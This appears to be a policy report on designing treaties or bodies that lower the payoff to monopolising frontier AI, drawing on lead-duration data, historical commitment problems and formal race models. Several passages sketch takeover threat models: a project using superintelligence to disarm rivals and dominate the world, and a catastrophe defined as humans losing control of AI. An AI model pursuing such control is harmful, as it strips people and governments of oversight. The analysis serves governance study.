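# Institutional designs that lower the payoff to controlling frontier AI

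## What sole control of frontier AI is worth, and to whom

A small number of companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable AI systems. A company or state that alone held such systems might gain income, military strength or political power over everyone else, which gives it a reason to race, to hoard what it has, or to seize what others have. Governments can respond with prohibitions and penalties, but they can also try to reduce the payoff to sole control. States and companies might do this by creating a body, through a treaty or contract, under which seizing or monopolising frontier AI brings little benefit. Whether this would work depends first on how much sole control is worth without such a body, and the evidence on that conflicts.

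Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stricter term for an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Definitions of AGI vary, so a forecast about AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Developers are the companies that train frontier systems, and compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run them. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Some developers publish their weights ("open-weight" models), while others keep them and sell access. The leader is the actor with the most capable systems, and a follower is an actor behind it that could still catch up.

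The payoff to control is how much more an actor gains from being the only one to hold a capability than from having it alongside others. For example, a country that cures a disease with frontier AI gets the cure whether or not its neighbours run the same model, so the cure is not part of the payoff to control.

### Four parts of the payoff

Commercial income is the easiest part of the value of sole control to observe. A sole seller can charge a premium because its customers have no alternative. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle-sized economies build frontier AI together, partly because they expect the market to tend towards monopoly, since training a frontier model costs more than $100 million while serving one more customer costs little. Competition increased in July 2026, when Moonshot, a Chinese developer,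 priced its new model Kimi K3 well below its American competitors. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported fresh doubts about how long US companies could charge top prices. The premium has survived so far. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Some of that difference arises because the Chinese companies tend to give their best models away, so it is a poor measure of the income that comes from the lead alone.

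Military advantage is harder to value. The best data is on cyberattacks, because governments test models for the ability to carry them out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) describes a joint evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US standards agency NIST. One test gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can produce a complete working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A gap that large suggests one side could mount some attacks that the other could not, although performance on a test is not the same as performance in a military campaign.

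The third part is power over one's own population or over rivals. When a state relies on another state's models, Abecassis and colleagues write, the supplier could copy sensitive data, degrade or cut off the service, withhold the newest capabilities, and press for better terms of trade. Domestically, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) worry in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that a privately built AGI might answer to one chief executive, who could then outwit or ignore the board and become a dictator in practice. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and a ruler with an automated army would need them less.

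The rest of the payoff is protection against someone else's sole control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer; the policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Even an actor with no wish to dominate anyone can have this motive. A reader called damc4, replying to MacAskill and Hadshar, suggested that this is because each extra unit of power is worth less than the last, so an official would lose more by losing power than they would gain by holding it alone. If that is right, many parties would happily trade their own chance of sole control for an assurance that nobody gets it. A body that could give such an assurance would remove this part of the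 payoff without paying anyone compensation.

### Short leads

The size of the other three parts depends heavily on how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the top spot. Their median stay was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

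The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which overstates the turnover among companies because developers often overtake themselves. For example, o1 displaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI led for 194 days without a break. GPT-5's 61 days in the lead ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores 150.48 to GPT-5's 150.00, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. A body dealing with companies and states should therefore expect leads longer than seven weeks but, on this record, well short of a year.

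Open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, offer another measure of the gap. According to Epoch AI, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, or six months if catching up requires a strictly higher score. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. First, open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Second, leading companies do not always release their best models. The second reason matters more for sole control, because an actor that wanted a monopoly on a capability would have reason to keep it off the market, and so out of the index.

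The lead between countries has been more stable. Epoch AI found, in data running to about the end of 2025, that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Estimates for any single model vary with the test. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released V4 Pro in April 2026. It matched American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, while NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the lag at about eight months. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, so its estimate deserves the most weight.

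80,000 Hours estimates that the US leads China in AI by six and a half months, and Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warns of a gap of up to nine. Neither supports the earlier suggestion in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the lead might have collapsed, made in July when Kimi K3 beat a recent Anthropic flagship in a popular ranking.

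Measuring a follower's lag in months can hide how large and uneven the gap in capability is. CAISI models the probability that a system solves a task as *p* = σ(θ − δ), where θ is the system's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scores 800, so under this model GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. The gap also varies by subject. Both models solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics competition, but on difficult hacking challenges GPT-5.5 solved 71%, while CAISI estimates from a sample that DeepSeek V4 would solve 32%. A follower can thus be close enough to undercut the leader's prices and still be far behind in hacking, which armed forces care about.

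### Compute, and what followers borrow

Followers have stayed this close with much less hardware. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of global AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. Measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip, they count roughly 1.08 million for the United States in October 2025, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined, which gives the United States an advantage of nearly five to one over China. 80,000 Hours gives a newer ratio of roughly 16 to one, but it probably measures something different. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes that ratio to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and describes it as training compute only. The shares from Abecassis and colleagues remain the better guide to how compute is spread across regions, though China's position in training may be weaker than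 15% suggests. National totals also combine the data centres of rival companies, so no single actor can direct the American 75% at one task, and states and companies face different constraints in any case.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China, now six to seven months behind the United States despite the gap in hardware, would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, buy similar training material at lower cost, and pick up ideas from publications, gossip and spying. A leader intent on sole control could cut off some of those channels. The short leads on record are between companies seeking customers, so they may not show how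 long a lead could last for a project that no longer sought them.

### A lead that compounds

MacAskill and Hadshar ask whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it, if its lead grew instead of eroding.

MacAskill and Hadshar assume that developers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers choose. Someone then has to choose those aims, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. The board would control the AGI and, through it, any systems the AGI goes on to build. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. If it is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gains what they call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world completely.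 It might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project itself would decide whether to hand power back, for example by publishing the weights.

In their account, whether this happens depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it can continue, how much the project relies on outside suppliers, and who runs it. A company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. A government has no higher authority above it, although other countries could obtain the weights by threatening war or withholding parts needed for chipmaking. A coalition of governments would be even harder to check, since it could include the entire chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside.

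The note nevertheless favors a coalition of democracies because it makes autocracy less likely. Its rough model assumes a 20% chance that any one democratic leader would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If the leaders of four countries would all have to join in, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, but only if each leader's choice is independent of the others'. In a reply to the note, Ebenezer Dukakis argued that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots, so one political movement could take over several governments at once.

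MacAskill and Hadshar call their list of what a superintelligent project could do speculative. They say that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, but that the evidence does not rule out an extreme one. They also list a less dramatic outcome, in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which collects their note with related pieces, describes most of the work as closer to work in progress and says that the organisation does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

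How fast a lead grows depends on how much AI speeds up the leader's research relative to everyone else's, and we lack that figure. If a leader is seven months ahead and its AI systems triple its pace while the follower's stays the same, then after half a year the leader has added 18 months of progress at the old rate and the follower six. The gap has grown from seven months to 19. If the follower copies the methods promptly, most of that growth never happens. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American lead may already be widening because US companies use AI to develop their next models. Public evidence for this is weak. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag of open models rose from three months, over 2023 to late 2025, to four in early 2026, which could be noise. Through June 2026, no model's lead had lasted.

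### Why the designer has to know which picture holds

If leads are short, a body can rely largely on sharing money and access. A party that already has a claim on the leader's revenue and a right to use its models gives up little by being a few months behind, and if somebody breaks the agreement, the others have time to find out and catch up. Under a compounding lead, those promises lose their value because a winner that no longer fears anyone can stop paying. The body must therefore prevent the breakaway, which takes fast detection and some hold over compute or weights before the lead opens up. The size of the prize is also part of the compliance condition, the inequality that holds when a party gains more by staying in an arrangement than by trying to seize sole control.

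If a designer counts on leads being short and they instead compound, the institution will work for years and then fail against the first party able to pull far ahead. Designing for a compounding lead means asking states for intrusive inspections and a surrender of control, which they may well refuse. If leads are in fact short, the designer may lose a modest agreement that would have been enough. Nobody yet knows which assumption is right, so it makes sense to write terms that tighten if evidence of a compounding lead appears. Such evidence would include the same developer staying on top for longer, a growing gap between released and unreleased models, or research inside the leading companies speeding up faster than followers can copy it.

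## When institutions can bind the powerful

Terms that tighten as a party's lead grows are useful only if that party still obeys them once it is ahead. No court has an army that could force a powerful government to keep a promise it made when it was weaker. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a bargain that would benefit all sides fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has grown. They have studied it mostly in kings, parliaments and the winners of wars. Some of their findings apply to AI, but others depend on conditions that advanced AI could remove.

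### What the strong gain by accepting limits

A state that wins a major war suddenly gains power over other states. Ikenberry (2000) argues in *After Victory* that it can use this power to dominate them, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order they will support. To build such an order, it must convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, so it joins institutions that restrict its own conduct as well as theirs. In return, they accept rules that favour it. The leading state gives up some immediate gains, but its position becomes easier to maintain because fewer states resist it, and is likely to last longer.

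Ikenberry calls an order constitutional to the extent that its institutions "limit the returns to power". Elections are a familiar example. The winning party governs for a few years but cannot use its time in office to make its victory permanent, so the losers can tolerate defeat. A body that lowers the payoff to controlling frontier AI would limit the returns to a technological lead in the same way.

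The historical support for this is uneven. Of the three settlements Ikenberry examines, those of 1815, 1919 and 1945, only the last fits the theory well. In 1815 a proposed general guarantee of security failed, mainly because undemocratic governments could not make binding promises; Russia's foreign policy, for example, followed the Tsar's eccentric personal views. In 1919 a bargain was possible, and Ikenberry blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on missed opportunities. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States, more dominant than any earlier victor, led the creation of the Bretton Woods economic institutions, the United Nations and NATO, though it tried to bind other states while keeping as much freedom as it could for itself. The order among the industrial democracies nevertheless outlived the Cold War, at least for the decade Ikenberry could observe.

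Ikenberry argues that two circumstances make such a deal easier. One is a large gap in power, because the leader then has more to offer and the weaker states have more to fear. The other is democracy, because outsiders can see how a democracy makes decisions and can lobby to change them. An American-led agreement among democracies would have both, but one that included China would lack the second, so his theory gives less reason to expect it to hold.

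A leader also has good reason to make concessions for a lasting order if it expects its advantage to fade, a condition that matters more for AI than it did in 1945. The leads recorded so far in AI have been short, which gives developers and their governments that reason, but a compounding lead would remove it.

England after 1688 shows more closely what a ruler gains from being bound, because the terms of loans to the Crown reflected how far lenders trusted it. The early Stuart kings had used threats to borrow. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid that year's interest but refused to return the principal, and he made the lenders renew the loan each year without further payment. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and did not repay any of the lenders until 1628.

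The wish to borrow again did not keep these kings honest. North and Weingast (1989) explain in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the benefits of a good reputation come later, and a king fighting for survival cares little about the future. Medieval kings also defaulted when they found another source of funds. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. An AI developer that needs investors, customers and chipmakers has reason to keep its promises to them, but, like Edward, it would have less reason to do so if its own systems could one day supply the money and the research.

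Parliament deposed James II in 1688 and kept the monarchy, but it took away the means of defaulting from the new king, William III. He needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or to change the terms of a loan. Parliament audited his spending and set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans. Judges no longer served at the king's pleasure. From 1694 the Bank of England handled the government's loans. If the Crown had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so a default on old loans would also have cut off new ones.

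North and Weingast give two reasons why William kept to these terms. Parliament had removed two kings in one century and could plausibly remove a third. It also agreed to give the Crown enough tax revenue to govern and to fight France, so William had less need to seize anyone's property. Although Parliament weakened the king in some ways, it made him richer overall, which a designer who thinks only about restraints will miss.

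The financial results were large. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, around 40% of national income. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. When a borrower can borrow far more at a lower interest rate, lenders probably consider the loans safer than before. North and Weingast grant that economic conditions contributed, but doubt they explain such a sudden change.

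The timing fits their argument less well. The government paid 14% several years after the settlement, and lenders took another four decades to accept 3%. Lenders seem to have waited to see the new rules at work. The founders of an AI body should expect similar caution. Its rules could be sound when signed and still earn little trust for years, which is a serious problem if a decisive lead might emerge within months.

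The English bargain also depended on the king's lack of a standing army. North and Weingast think the outcome would very likely have been different if England had had one, because the Crown would have controlled it. A leader with an automated army would have what the Stuarts lacked. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader still competing for power can beat an absolutist by accepting constitutional limits, because supporters believe the promises of a leader they can hold to account. That is an argument for accepting limits early, while a leader still needs supporters.

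### What keeps a limit in force

A limit on a ruler has little effect unless other people act when the ruler breaks it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem. Citizens can stop a ruler if enough of them resist together, but anyone who resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing. Because their situations differ, citizens find it hard to agree on a common position without help. In Weingast's game, two groups restrain the ruler by agreeing to rebel together if he violates the rights of either. Without such an agreement, the ruler can rob one group and leave the other alone.

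James II issued new charters to English boroughs that shut out his Whig opponents, and only one of the 104 members of Parliament those boroughs returned was a Whig. The Whigs alone could not stop him. He lost the throne after he turned on his own supporters too, which united the country against him. An AI leader could avoid that mistake by cutting off one follower's access to its models while offering another better terms. The favoured follower would have little reason to object. To prevent this, members of a joint body would have to treat a breach against any of them as a breach against all.

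This kind of enforcement does not require a world government. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) describes how a community with no central enforcer can uphold rules through collective punishment. States are in roughly this position, although a community of two or three great powers has few members to punish a violator.

Losing must also be bearable. Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* explains why by imagining a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winner governs and takes more than half of what there is to share, the loser gets the rest, and they toss again when the term ends. Both sides would do better in the short run by breaking this arrangement. But the loser may prefer to wait rather than rebel if it has a good enough chance of winning later, and a winner who refuses to toss again could start a fight that would leave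 it worse off than giving up office would.

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turns this into an inequality. Let *e* be a party's chance of winning each election, *f* its chance of taking power permanently by force, and *d* the fraction of the country's value that fighting would destroy. The party prefers elections if

*e* ≥ (1 − *d*) × *f*

If fighting would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, a party with an 80% chance of winning by force would need at least a 64% chance of winning elections to prefer them to fighting. Its opponent, with a 20% chance by force, would need at least 16%. Both conditions hold if the stronger party's electoral chance is between 64% and 84%. If fighting would destroy half the value, the range widens to between 40% and 90%. A constitution can therefore share power unequally and still survive, provided each side gets something close to what it could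 take by force.

The range of settlements both sides would accept shrinks as fighting destroys less. MacAskill and Hadshar's superintelligent project might disarm its rivals without bloodshed, destroying almost nothing. If fighting destroys nothing (*d* = 0), the range narrows to a single point, and the stronger party will accept no less than the full share it could expect to seize.

Przeworski's figures on real democracies are consistent with this. No democracy in his data fell in a country with an income per head above $6,055 (in 1985 dollars), the level of Argentina in 1976, while democracies in countries below $1,000 could expect to last about eight years. Democracies fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, attributes the effect of income to how much people in a rich country would risk by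 turning against democracy. The data end in the 1990s, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, similarly argue from the long survival of the US Constitution that a lasting constitution must lower the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful groups, and help citizens recognise a breach together.

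Przeworski argues that fixing each side's share once in a contract and letting the strongest party run everything would fail, because no contract can cover every situation. Whoever governs decides the matters the contract leaves open, and can use those decisions to weaken the other parties until they can no longer enforce it. His remedy is to let control over those decisions change hands. An AI agreement under which one member ran the frontier system and paid the others a fixed income would have the same weakness. The operator would decide what to train next, which safety problems justified a delay in access, and who received the newest model.

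Fearon is not satisfied with the coin-toss account, because parties that only wanted to share power over time could do it better with an actual coin, weighted to match their military strength. He thinks elections are useful because they give everyone the same information. In one of his models, each citizen can see what the ruler gives them but not what the ruler gives anyone else, and a protest works only above a certain size. Without elections, the ruler keeps everything, because nobody can tell whether others have reason to protest. A fixed election date changes this, because if the ruler cancels the vote, everyone sees it and knows that the others have seen it.

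An AI agreement could easily borrow the idea. If the members publish inspection dates in advance, nobody has to prove a breach when a government refuses to admit the inspectors. Partial cheating is harder to handle, because a government could admit inspectors to every declared data centre and keep an undeclared one, just as a ruler can hold an election and rig some of the count.

### When power shifts too fast

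All of this assumes that the parties' strength stays roughly the same. Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* shows that if power is about to shift far enough in one step, two fully informed states may fight even though both would prefer a peaceful division.

His condition is easier to follow in simplified notation. Two sides divide a benefit worth 1 each year. Both multiply next year's value by δ, a number below 1, so the stream of benefits is worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). If they fought today, the rising side could secure *R* and the declining side *D*. If they waited a year, the rising side could secure a larger amount, *R′*.

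The declining side will keep the peace only if that is worth at least *D*. The most generous offer the rising side can make is to hand over the whole of this year's benefit. It can promise to be generous next year too, but by then it can secure *R′* by fighting, so the other side can count on no more than *B* − *R′*. Peace fails if even this best offer is too small:

*D* > 1 + δ(*B* − *R′*)

Since 1 + δ*B* equals *B*, the same condition can be written as

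δ*R′* − *R* > *B* − (*R* + *D*)

The left side is how much the rising party's fighting position improves. The right side is what both parties together would lose by fighting. A bargain fails when that improvement is larger than their combined loss.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so *B* is 10, and a war would destroy a fifth of that, leaving 8 for the winner. Peace saves 2. The rising side has a 30% chance of winning today, so *R* is 2.4 and *D* is 5.6. If its chance will be 60% next year, its position improves by 1.92, which is just under 2, so a bargain is possible. If its chance will be 70%, its position improves by 2.64, and the declining side does better to attack now. But if the rise from 30% to 70% takes ten years, at four points a year, its position improves by only about 0.05 in the first year and by far less than 2 in every later year.

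Neither side in this account has to be aggressive or mistaken. The rising side may sincerely want to share later, and the declining side may believe it, but neither can bind the stronger government that will be in place next year. A fast-growing AI lead could create the same situation. Followers who expected to be helpless in a year would have reason to sabotage the leader now, or to threaten war to get access to its model weights. An agreement that spread the leader's gains over several years instead of several months could prevent this without changing who ended up ahead.

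### Whether institutions do any of the work

Some scholars of international relations doubt that institutions restrain powerful states. John Mearsheimer made the best-known case in his 1994 article *The False Promise of International Institutions*. Great powers, he argues, create institutions that suit their interests, so the institutions reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. States also worry about relative gains, so a government may refuse a deal that makes it richer if a dangerous rival would gain more. Frontier AI is an obvious subject for that worry.

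NATO offers a partial test. The realist school, to which Mearsheimer belongs, generally expected NATO to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone, and Ikenberry takes its survival as evidence against realism. But he also reports two realist explanations. The United States may have been so strong that balancing against it was hopeless, or it may have used its resources to keep its allies content. NATO's survival therefore fits both theories fairly well. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's account of how victors restrain themselves but doubts that institutions such as NATO bound them.

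Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied to Mearsheimer in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They accept that power and interest shape institutions but deny that this makes institutions useless, and ask why governments would work so hard to build and keep them if they had no effect. In their view, members can learn through an institution what the others are doing, and a selfish state that knows others are complying may find it worthwhile to comply too.

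I don't expect counting treaties to settle this dispute, but the dispute does suggest a useful test for a proposed AI body. If the body has only a signed text, Mearsheimer's objection applies in full, because the text will last only as long as the balance of power behind it. The objection is weaker against a body that changes what members know about each other's data centres, or that places chips and model weights where no single member can take them. Such a body would alter the distribution of power that Mearsheimer thinks decisive.

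In their 1996 article *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raise a different difficulty. They suspect that states obey most of their treaties most of the time because most treaties ask for little. Other scholars, notably Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, had inferred from high compliance and rare punishment that enforcement matters little, and attributed most breaches to unclear terms or a lack of administrative capacity. Downs and his co-authors measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits, but they also increase the gain from cheating, so they need stronger punishments.

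Shallow agreements can still produce information and habits of inspection that later agreements build on. But a promise to give up sole control of frontier AI would be among the deepest a state could make. High compliance with ordinary treaties gives almost no evidence about whether states would keep that promise. Several years of compliance would give almost none either if no member had been able to break away.

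### The compliance condition

The formula here for a party deciding whether to stay in an AI agreement is this report's own illustration and does not appear in any of these works. It extends Fearon's comparison between elections and force, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the parts interact.

Count everything that the members together receive in a year under the agreement as 1, and let *s* be one party's share. If the party tries to seize sole control and succeeds, it gets *v*, the part of that total value that sole control would yield. This can be well below 1, either because the seizure destroys some of the value or because some of it depends on other members' chips, data or custom. If the attempt fails, the party gets nothing. With a chance *p* of success, it stays in if

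*s* ≥ *p* × *v*

Now let the other members watch. There is a chance *q* that they catch the attempt in time to stop it, so *p* applies only to the cases that they miss:

*s* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *p* × *v*

Trying also costs something, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. The party has to build hidden facilities and may lose trade. Call this cost *k*, spread over the years and measured as a fraction of annual value. The full condition is

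*s* ≥ (1 − *q*) × *p* × *v* − *k*

Suppose a strong party has an 80% chance of seizing sole control if nobody is watching. Sole control would yield the whole value, and the attempt would use up 10% of it. The party must receive 70% of the value (0.8 − 0.1) before it prefers to stay. If the others have a 50% chance of catching the attempt, and the design reduces the yield from sole control to 60% of the value, the required share falls to 14% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.1).

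| Design | *p* | *q* | *v* | *k* | Share required | Equally strong parties it could satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 70% | 1 |
| Detection only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 30% | 3 |
| Smaller prize only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 38% | 2 |
| Detection and smaller prize | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14% | 7 |

The last column follows from the fact that shares cannot add up to more than 100%. Without safeguards, an agreement could satisfy one dominant power by giving it 70%, as long as the other members were too weak to attempt a seizure themselves, but it could not satisfy two powers that each had a good chance of success. The members would have to change *p*, *q*, *v* or *k* before any division of shares could satisfy both. The effects of the safeguards also overlap. Detection lowers the required share by 40 percentage points on its own, but by only 24 once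 the prize is smaller.

The condition assumes that a party caught cheating loses its entire share, and the result is sensitive to this assumption. If the others only reprimand the party and let it keep its share, the required share under the best design in the table rises from 14% to 35%, because a party that fails loses only what it put into the attempt. A generous withdrawal clause could cause a similar problem, since a party that leaves lawfully has less need to hide its preparations.

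The condition leaves out several things, and fear is probably the most important. It assumes that a party that stays will receive *s*. If the party believes there is a 30% chance that someone else will seize control first and leave it with nothing, staying is worth only 0.7 × *s*, and the 14% becomes 20%. This holds even if the true chance is close to zero, because the party acts on what it believes.

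Power can also change after the parties sign. Under the best design in the table, a party with a 20% chance of success would stay in for any share. With an 80% chance, it would need a 14% share. If its AI systems then allowed it to evade detection and manage without the other members, it would need 70%. A share fixed at the start would then be far too small, and members who foresaw this would have the reason Powell describes to act before it happened. Stafford and Trager have separately modelled how sharing technology changes the followers' chances as well as the leader's.

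Finally, the condition treats a state or company as one person. A president or chief executive who expected to rule after a seizure might value sole control far more than their country or shareholders would, and might leave them to bear the losses. Such a leader could break an agreement that was plainly good for the country. Parliament's threat worked on English kings partly because they would have suffered personally, as Charles I did when he was executed and James II did when he was deposed. An agreement that punishes only the national economy may do little to deter the leader who decides whether to break it.

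## How far a smaller prize slows a race

The compliance condition describes a party deciding whether to break away. Long before that point, developers divide their compute between building more capable systems and safety, and the size of the prize affects that choice too. In most of economists' formal models of such races, developers slow down when coming first matters less, but the models differ on how much they slow down and whether a rule on speed is also needed.

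Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a given level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its effort on safety, and the team with the highest score builds the technology. The less careful the winner was, the more likely a disaster becomes. Teams take more risks when they are close in capability, and when they would hate to see a rival win. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object to the model's extreme assumptions that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, a small lead only improves a team's odds of winning. They find that, for most parameter values, a race is at least as dangerous when small leads count for more.

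Naudé and Dimitri (2020) model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. When they add a second prize for useful AI that falls short of AGI, teams invest more, because a failed attempt at AGI still earns something. Naudé and Dimitri welcome this, since higher spending keeps weaker teams out. But it is a drawback for a body that wants to slow the race, because adding a second prize without reducing the first raises the total reward for racing. In the same model, a tax on the winner lowers investment.

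### A race with a shared risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the prize matters. In the paper's model, three developers go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, puts 5% into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. If all three put half their compute into capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months.

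A catastrophe, which Gan interprets as humans losing control of AI, destroys the value of all three developers wherever it starts. Gan measures the risk as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. The sum of the hazards over the takeoff period is the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

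Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also means developers spend more months running dangerous systems. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. With Gan's baseline numbers, the benefit of added safety knowledge is larger than the harm from longer exposure. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, *V*, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard, *H*. If *V* is 1%, an extra month lowers *H* by 0.01. *V* is larger when developers are moving faster.

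A developer that gets through takeoff keeps its business, worth *B*. One of the three also wins a prize, Π, which stands for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by e^κ, so κ (kappa) measures how decisive the contest is. If κ were zero, all three would be equally likely to win, whenever they arrived. With κ at 0.075, a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, and a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

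Two more symbols complete the model. *N* is the number of developers, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn:

π = Π / (Π + *N* × *B*)

Gan sets π at 0.5. With three developers, the prize is then worth three times as much as each business.

### What a developer wants in return for a month's delay

Suppose the three developers are level and one of them considers arriving a month earlier. It would get its money sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25%. It would also have a better chance of winning the prize. For a developer whose chance is 1/*N*, a month's head start adds κ × (*N* − 1)/*N*² to that chance. Multiplying this by the prize, and dividing by the developer's expected earnings of (Π + *N* × *B*)/*N*, gives the gain as a fraction of those earnings:

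κ × (*N* − 1) × π / *N*

With three developers this is 2.5% a month, ten times the gain from getting the money sooner.

Against this the developer sets the extra danger. Arriving a month earlier adds *V* to the hazard on a developer's own path, but that path accounts for only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard. The developer therefore stops speeding up when

*V* / *N* = *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π / *N*

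Multiplying both sides by *N* gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

*V* = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

With Gan's numbers, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

Now suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all three developers, at the level that maximises their joint earnings. Nobody gains a head start, so the prize no longer rewards speed, and the share reflects the whole industry's hazard. The hurdle falls to *r*, or 0.25%. Racing developers thus turn down months of delay that they would all accept under a common rule, including some worth 30 times the common rule's hurdle.

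Only 0.5 percentage points of the difference arise because each developer ignores the danger it creates for the others. The other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. A body can reduce that part by making the prize (π) smaller or early arrival less decisive (κ).

### Pooling half the prize

Gan calculates how far developers would slow down in several cases.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
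|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| No speed-dependent contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
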